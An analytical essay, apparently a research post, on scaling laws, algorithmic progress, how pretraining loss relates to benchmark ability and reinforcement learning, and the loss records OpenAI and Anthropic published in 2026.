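Two other results support the finding that the transformer's gain grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol, who found in 2021 that transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech. Ho and colleagues note that Hernandez and Brown found a 2017 transformer matched an older recurrent network at translation with 61 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels. The evidence that the gain grows is therefore fairly good, but the estimate of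 352 is much less certain.

### The choice of reference

If the efficiency gain from a better algorithm grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method serves as the reference. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year and only increase the compute, by a factor of 4.1 a year, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the typical growth rate for notable models. Efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year if the reference is an LSTM. If it is an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

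Both figures are correct. An LSTM would fall further behind every year even though the developers would have discovered nothing, so a rate measured against an old method can stay high for years while current methods do not improve.

This helps to explain why the published rates differ so much. The table converts each estimate to a yearly factor.

| Estimate | Measured at | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
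| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments | Loss of 5.3, tiny models | 1.2 |
| NanoGPT, same text | GPT-2's loss | 1.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 |
| Patel and Han | 10^19 FLOP, including better text | 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | Typical compute of 2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Loss of published models | 2.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmarks | Leading models | 6 |

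Estimates from small runs are lower than estimates for large ones, which is consistent with gains growing with scale. But the estimates also cover different years and tasks, and the highest one includes improvements made after pretraining, so scale can't be the whole explanation.

Forethought estimates how much of the measured progress would remain if compute stopped growing. It uses an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, which found a 21,400-fold total gain. With every run held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain drops to 155-fold. Forethought spreads this over 2017 to 2025 and finds that efficiency doubles about every 13 months, compared with about every 7 when compute grows. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets a doubling time of about 18 months. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the move to transformers, which can't happen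 again.

### Do better algorithms bend the curve?

Toby Ord's claim that better algorithms lower the compute needed without changing the exponent fits most of these inventions. The exponent was 0.089 for the transformer with older components and 0.093 for the modern one, and changing the optimizer made little difference to the slope. Hestness and colleagues also found that new designs shifted the curve without changing its slope. The claim does not fit the two largest items in the reconstruction, replacing the LSTM and dividing compute better, which both made the curve steeper.

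For someone training a transformer today, both changes are in the past. The mixture of experts may be a third exception. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a constant gain of 2 from it, but Forethought cites two papers that found larger gains, about 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one and about 20 at 10^20 FLOP in the other. In both, the gain kept growing with compute. The estimates differ too much to settle the size of the gain, but they suggest that gains from newer inventions can also grow with compute.

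Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes another kind of scale dependence. Multi-query attention saves memory by letting parts of a transformer share some of their stored values. It helps little in small models but became important as models grew. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, helped at every size.

The curve is still shallow, even with the bends that researchers have found. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the compute needed grows as about the 15th and 11th powers of the inverse of the reducible loss.

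The absolute exponents are also less certain than the gap between the transformer and the LSTM. For transformers, Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave 0.154, while Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093. That difference is larger than the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' transformer and LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues attribute it to different text and tokens. They used the same text and tokens for both their networks, so this problem affects the gap between them less.

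### Measuring every few months

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale dependence matters much less when new algorithms are compared with recent ones. He asks whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could speed up progress without more computing hardware. Estimates of past progress would overstate this possibility if that progress depended on growing compute. But he thinks AI companies probably compare each new model with their own methods from a few months or a year earlier, so compute has little time to grow between the two.

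In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company runs the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

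The exponents measured by Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough check of Davidson's argument. If a new method's advantage over the old one grew with compute as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, tripling the compute would inflate the measured gain by a factor of about 1.5. Compute grows 4.1 times a year, so a comparison over three months would inflate the gain by only about 15%. For most new methods, the advantage grows more slowly than that, if it grows at all. Davidson's argument therefore seems sound for companies that compare methods over such short periods, but it doesn't apply to estimates that compare today's models with LSTMs.

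Frequent measurement misses the growth in an invention's benefit as training runs get larger. Suppose an invention gives a 1.1-fold gain when developers adopt it and a fourfold gain after several years of larger training runs. Comparing new methods with those from the previous few months captures only the 1.1-fold gain, because both sides of each later comparison already use the invention. This approach is right for measuring how much progress new ideas bring at constant compute, but an explanation of why today's models are so much better than those of 2017 must include the full fourfold gain.

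Finding better algorithms may also depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention could have no effect on a small model, or even harm it, yet greatly improve a large one. Researchers limited to small runs would probably discard it. Forethought adds that larger runs make such inventions easier to notice, since even a poor version of the transformer would now easily beat an LSTM. Holding compute fixed could therefore slow the search for new methods as well as reduce the gains from existing ones. But it might also let researchers explore their current scale more thoroughly, and nobody has measured how much is left to find there. Davidson asks AI companies to publish comparisons at constant compute, which would show how much their recent gains depend on scale.

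## Does a small drop in loss mean a small gain in ability?

Loss is the usual measure of language models, but people use them to finish tasks, and success at a task can rise much faster than loss falls. Ord judged the returns in loss to be poor but thought the practical benefits might be far larger.

Suppose a task takes many steps in a row and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability p^n. The length it completes half the time is therefore

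n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance on a task of about 138 steps, so half a percentage point of accuracy doubles the length of task the model can do. The average penalty per step falls by only 0.005 nats. If one token in ten were such a step, the loss over the whole text would fall by 0.0005 nats, compared with Chinchilla's total loss of 1.97.

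Under the formula, the length of task a model completes can grow exponentially even when extra training data brings diminishing returns in error per step. This happens if the error falls as a power of the data and the data grows exponentially. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* offers roughly this explanation for METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. METR's original plot showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

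If long tasks were chains of equal steps, the error per step would have to halve every four months, or three times a year. By the corrected Hoffmann fit, halving the reducible loss three times takes about 118,000 times the compute. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, and even the highest estimate of algorithmic progress multiplies that by only six. So either errors on these tasks fell much faster than loss did, or the chain is a poor model of the tasks, and probably both.

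The chain model predicts that the task length an AI model completes 80% of the time should always be about a third of the length it completes half the time. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that the two lengths used to grow at the same rate but have recently diverged, which is some evidence against the chain model.

A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* rejects the chain for software, science and engineering, and instead compares them to improving a house. The commenter argues that someone can eventually build anything if they improve things more often than they break them, but gets nowhere if they break things more often. On this view, raising the share of good steps from 49% to 51% matters more than raising it from 99% to 99.5%.

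Real work probably lies between the two pictures, because people and models can fix some of their mistakes. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of its errors. Then only one step in 1,000 ruins the task, and the model completes a 693-step task half the time. If it fixes 95% of its errors, that length doubles to 1,386 steps, even though the model errs just as often.

Doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold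 increases.

### Test scores against compute

For a while, scores on some tests rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Denain (2025) measured this on two tests for Epoch AI in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they couldn't handle the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set of mathematics competition questions, it rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

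Chinchilla used a little less than 10^24 FLOP. By the corrected Hoffmann fit, ten times its compute would lower the total loss by about 3%. In this range, then, a 3% fall in loss went with roughly 12 to 17 more correct answers per hundred. The comparison is loose because Denain's models were trained on different text, and many had better training recipes.

These slopes describe models up to early 2025 and can't be applied to current ones. Denain left out o1 and many other top models because they lacked compute estimates, and newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 were already beating older ones trained with the same compute. The trend also can't stay linear as scores approach 100%. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model at 60% would reach 100% after about two and a half such increases.

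The multi-step example suggests an S-curve rather than a straight line. If a problem takes 20 steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right solves it 12% of the time. At 95% the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Scores start low, rise steeply and then level off, even if accuracy on the individual steps improves smoothly.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used such curves to test how well compute predicts scores. It covered 36 models of 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. A scaling law first converted each model's size and amount of training text into an expected loss. A fitted S-curve then converted that loss into a score on MMLU or on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks. To check the method, the researchers set aside the strongest models' results and predicted them from those of the weaker models.

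Predictions of the combined scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average. Single tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors under 10%, but some had far larger ones. The method also needed models that had already made some progress, because there is almost nothing to fit a curve to before scores start to rise.

Multiple-choice tasks were particularly hard to predict. A likely reason is that loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 20% to 30%. The loss falls by 0.41 nats, a large improvement. But if the model also raises the probability of one wrong option from 19% to 35%, it now picks that option and gets the question wrong. Averaging over many questions evens out these cases,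 which helps explain why combined scores are more predictable.

### One scale for many tests

A single test only separates models for which it is neither too easy nor too hard. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, then chooses these numbers so that a standard formula fits the observed scores:

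expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty))).

The constant a measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if results from other models link their benchmarks. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

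A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. It should score 73% when a × (ability − difficulty) is 1, and 88% when it is 2. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, points out that these steps in ability are equal only because the formula defines them that way. Ten points on the ECI near 130 need not be the same gain in useful ability as ten points near 150. Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular tests, and has some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do so more aggressively.

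The highest score has nevertheless followed a fairly simple trend. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Such models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Other models improved by only 6 points a year.

### Higher scores at the same loss

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). But loss is measured on the base model, so it doesn't reflect anything developers do to the model afterwards.

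The table shows how large a gain in ability can accompany a small drop in loss. The losses are for OpenAI's own code. Both the losses and the scores on Anthropic's index come from *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. Anthropic's index uses Epoch AI's method but adds internal benchmarks, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains, so a point on Anthropic's index isn't exactly equal to a point on Epoch AI's.

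| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had similar losses, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

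A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, had a loss 3% below GPT-4o's and scored about 9 points higher on the ECI. At 6 points a year, that is about a year and a half of progress for non-reasoning models. Some of the gain may have come from better training after pretraining, so 9 points is probably an upper estimate of the gain from the lower loss.

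Loss can also change while ability stays almost the same. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that a developer could make the loss look worse by altering the training set-up, with almost no harm to the model.

### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, including text full of mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and a program checks the results, for example by running the model's code against tests. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Because the reward can depend on the whole task, the model can learn to check its work and recover from errors. This should help a great deal on long tasks, judging by the earlier arithmetic.

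To illustrate where the compute goes, suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 64 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long.

1. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the 640,000 tokens take 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP.
2. Training on those tokens takes another 6 FLOP per parameter for each one, or 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP.
3. The total is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP for one problem, and 5 × 10^23 for a million problems.

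Pretraining the same model on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so reinforcement learning on a million problems would add about 40% to the pretraining compute. In pretraining, every token provides a correction, while this form of reinforcement learning may provide only a pass or fail for each 10,000-token attempt. Reinforcement learning therefore takes a lot of compute to teach general facts, but it trains the model on something much closer to what users want.

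Public figures for real runs are scarce. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* thought that Grok 4, released in 2025, used almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If so, one source of rapid progress, the faster growth of reinforcement learning compute, was temporary. A developer that uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining can raise that amount a hundredfold while only about doubling the total. Once the two are equal, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total unless pretraining compute shrinks. The commenter estimated that this catch-up would give the trend in time horizons a one-time boost of less than a year.

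The timing of progress at different companies gives some support to the idea of a one-off change. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the ECI scores by developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. The competing explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that AI coding agents had begun to accelerate AI development, which they were too weak to do in 2024. The data for each company are sparse, and both causes could have contributed.

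### Compute spent on the answer

Reasoning models also use more compute for each prompt. For the model with 100 billion parameters, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 19,500 tokens of reasoning, the total is 4 × 10^15 FLOP, or 40 times as much.

Training happens once, but every answer uses this compute again. About 300 million of the longer answers would use as much compute as all of pretraining. A scientist with one important question may happily pay for far more reasoning than these answers use, but a company that answers billions of routine questions may not.

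More compute at answering time helps most when there is a way to recognise a good answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent. With ten attempts, at least one is correct 89% of the time. If a program can check the answers, the user gets nearly all of that gain. Without a check, the model has to choose among its own attempts, and the correct ones may be in the minority.

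This effect is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models brought a single jump, then improvement two to three times as fast as before. But developers scaled up reinforcement learning, lengthened the reasoning and used more compute on each answer in the same few months, so we can't tell from the trends how much each contributed.

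The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did show a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Gains elsewhere may have been smaller.

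If progress depended mainly on ever more expensive answers, it would slow when users stopped paying for them. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent progress probably has another source. A reader proposed checking whether the cost of running the models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks. If it does, longer tasks are getting more expensive per hour of work, and if it doubles more slowly, they are getting cheaper.

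### Progress at a fixed perplexity

GPT-4o and o3 came out when reinforcement learning was new. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast ability rose at a fixed loss after that, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured how well each base model predicted text published after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in how they split text into tokens. He then fitted each finished model's ECI score as a function of the base model's log-perplexity and the release date.

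The fit explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Scores at a fixed perplexity therefore rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores, with an interval of 35% to 75%. It made little difference whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

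The date stands in for everything that improved apart from perplexity, including reinforcement learning, longer answers and any tuning towards the benchmarks. If makers of open-weight models do more of that tuning, as Epoch AI suspects, 6.9 points overstates the gain in real ability. Results varied more when restricted to one developer, though the 52% figure stayed within the error bars of every check.

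Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate carries over to the closed models of the leading companies. OpenAI gained 18 points in less than a year at nearly constant loss, which is much faster than the estimate, but that included the first large gains from reasoning. A steady rate is a better guide for a company that already has those gains. Even then, a company that couldn't lower its perplexity would probably put more effort into other methods and might improve faster than the past rate.

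In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that pretraining plays the larger role and that other methods mostly harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in OpenAI's figures between the pretraining of GPT-4 and that of GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. Both could be right, because reinforcement learning can only reward a successful attempt if the base model sometimes makes one. The same method may achieve more with a better base model, in which case there is no fixed way to divide the credit between pretraining and what follows it.

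### When only one trend breaks

The pattern reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the rate of decline rose from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which is part of the capability update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

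On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indices let models use as many tokens as they need, so improving at either can raise the score. The scores of OpenAI's models could have risen steadily if the gains came mainly from better use of tokens while loss was nearly flat, and mainly from better prediction later. METR describes this explanation as possible, in a type of note that gets less review than its research reports.

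Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough check. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its ECI score 8.8 points higher, or about 3 points for each 0.01 of loss. At that rate, the slow fall in loss before 2026 would have added about 7 points a year, half of the actual 14-point annual rise in ECI. Better use of tokens could plausibly have supplied the other half. But the faster fall since then would add about 49 points a year, several times the actual rise. Slower gains from better token use can't explain that gap, even if those gains dropped to zero.

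So the ECI gain that goes with a given drop in loss has probably changed as well, or one pair of models is a bad guide to it. The faster fall in loss may also be partly specific to OpenAI's code. METR's explanation could be tested by giving old and new models the same small number of output tokens. If the explanation is right, gains in ability measured this way should have sped up along with the fall in loss.

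### High scores and unusable work

A higher index score doesn't guarantee a similar gain in useful work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) list several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Test designers often choose questions because they separate new models from old ones, regardless of what people can do. They also favour questions that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

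Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it expects of people. The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee.

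METR has seen similar gaps. According to Newsroom America, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

Success rates compound across requirements too, as they do across steps. If a piece of work has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. Raising the 65% to 80% would look like a big improvement on a marking scheme, but the work would still meet all ten requirements only 11% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, the model would have to meet each one about 93% of the time.

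## Have frontier models followed the predicted curve?

The scaling laws above come from models small enough for researchers to train in large numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic train far larger ones. OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026, and Anthropic did the same in December. Both records give loss by date rather than by compute, so we can't use them to test a scaling exponent. But we can compare them with what a scaling law predicts for a company whose compute grows steadily. OpenAI's loss fell more slowly than predicted until early 2026 and has probably fallen faster than predicted since, while Anthropic's has fallen more evenly.

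The companies released the figures as part of a debate in which Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss. Kaplan replied that such limits would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that was held out of training. The first two values below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other four are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' figures. The last column converts each loss into the average probability (geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct next token.

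| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of 4 to 10, according to Techkoll.

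The slower line combines a sharp drop with a long plateau. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than a decline of 0.022 a year would produce between late 2022 and February 2026. After GPT-4, loss barely changed for almost three years, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, so they probably don't represent three separate pretraining runs. The plateau partly reflects how long OpenAI kept building on similar base models.

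### What steady growth predicts

Under a standard scaling law, steady growth in compute makes loss fall more and more slowly:

1. The loss is E + K × C^(−a), where E is the irreducible loss.
2. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the reducible part of the loss is multiplied by g^(−a) each year.
3. Suppose physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year and better algorithms multiply that by 2.7, the regression estimate given earlier. Then g is about 11. With the corrected Hoffmann exponent of 0.178, the reducible loss falls by 35% a year.
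4. Each year's 35% is taken from a smaller remainder. A reducible loss of 0.40 falls by 0.14 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.06 in the third.

On a plot of loss against date, this gives a curve that flattens out. OpenAI's record bends the other way.

Which part of the record is unusual depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. The table therefore shows, for several possible values of the irreducible loss, how much the loss should fall in a year from 0.88, roughly where METR's two lines meet. The last column uses the lower exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small transformers.

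| Assumed floor | Predicted fall, exponent 0.178 | Predicted fall, exponent 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The earlier rate of 0.022 a year is below every value in the table. The later rate of 0.156 is above all but one, although it only slightly exceeds the value for a floor of 0.5 and the higher exponent. OpenAI probably doesn't expect a floor as high as 0.7, since it talks about models reaching 0.68 to 0.70.

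From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year, near the bottom of the predicted range. This long-run average is consistent with an ordinary scaling law, but the timing of the decline doesn't fit steady growth. The comparison is rough because the exponents behind the predicted range come from other kinds of text.

### Why the fall sped up

There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be true. They make different predictions.

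| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Catch-up after a stall | The fast fall ends once OpenAI is back on trend, and companies that never stalled show no such drop |
| Better algorithms | Newer models have a lower loss at the same compute, and rivals improve as the methods spread |
| A jump in compute | Newer models are further along the same curve of loss against compute |
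| AI help with research | The fall keeps speeding up as AI improves, at every company that relies on it |
| A measurement artefact | The break shrinks or disappears on other text |

gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump was a catch-up and that public information already explains most of it. Many people believe OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model known as Spud as two years of research yielding results all at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the date of METR's break.

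gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for another large run, or several overlapping ones. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing capacity that it had not been able to exploit before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and faults METR for leaving it out.

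The size of the fall fits this account. Dropping from 0.88 to 0.761 takes about 8 times as much effective compute, assuming a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.178. A floor of 0.3 would lower that to about 4 times, and a floor of 0.6 would raise it to about 22. If OpenAI had kept its pretraining compute flat for two years while the usual amount grew 4.1-fold a year, catching up would have taken 17 times as much compute. A jump in compute could therefore explain most or all of the fall without new algorithms, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used.

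Better algorithms probably contributed too. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov estimated that pretraining methods new in 2026 are equivalent to about tripling the compute. With the same floor and exponent as before, that would lower the loss by about 0.07, more than half of the fall since February. But Nesov sees signs of these methods in the loss of one of Anthropic's new models, so the estimate isn't independent of the loss records.

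*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the AI company Magic, provides separate evidence by comparing Magic's pretraining with other developers', using loss on private code. It cites efficiency gains over the earlier Kimi K2 of 2.5 times for Kimi K3 and 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark. Gains of that size would lower the reducible loss by 15% to 19%. Several developers therefore seem to have found better methods, which would help OpenAI's loss fall but wouldn't explain why it had been flat for so long.

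The evidence that AI systems sped up the research is weaker, and most of it concerns Anthropic. METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the speed-up, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

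Pachocki's description suggests that AI has played a limited role so far. In an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), he said that OpenAI's model helps turn an idea into something that works by suggesting things the researcher hadn't thought of, but doesn't come up with the main ideas or run a research programme. He speaks of a wave of AI-driven advances in pretraining as a possibility for the coming months. If his account is right, AI may have made the 2026 fall somewhat faster but probably wasn't the main cause.

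### Could the break be an artefact?

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

A small test set makes each model's measured loss less certain. But every model is scored on the same code, so unusually easy or hard code shifts all the losses in the same direction, and the differences between models are more reliable than the losses themselves. A bias that favours newer models would be a bigger problem. For example, if OpenAI's engineers wrote some of the test code with the help of recent models, models of the same family might predict it unusually well. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

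The graph may also not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary. Larger vocabularies tend to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a 5% higher loss per token, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.861 on the old scale. Progress between the two models would then barely show on the graph.

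That could make the plateau look flatter than it was. It can't explain the fall in 2026, two years after the switch, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Training details can also change the loss without making a model much better or worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining and the use of additional training objectives. A developer that changed such details in early 2026 could have produced a small break. The ability indices show no matching break, which also suggests that the break may be an artefact, although the previous section gave other possible reasons for the mismatch.

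Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the main explanations for the 2026 fall in loss. If the old and new models lay on one curve, more compute would explain the fall. If the new models were clearly below the old curve, better algorithms or data would explain it, whether people or AI systems had found them. Measuring the same models on several other text collections would test whether the fall is an artefact, and reporting the loss per character would remove the tokenizer problem.

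### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's record begins with Claude 1. 机器之心 lists these values from the company's chart:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
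| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 can't be compared directly, because the companies used different test data and even a mediocre model has a low loss on repetitive text. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, and even those depend on how far each company's loss is from the lowest possible loss on its test data, which is unknown.

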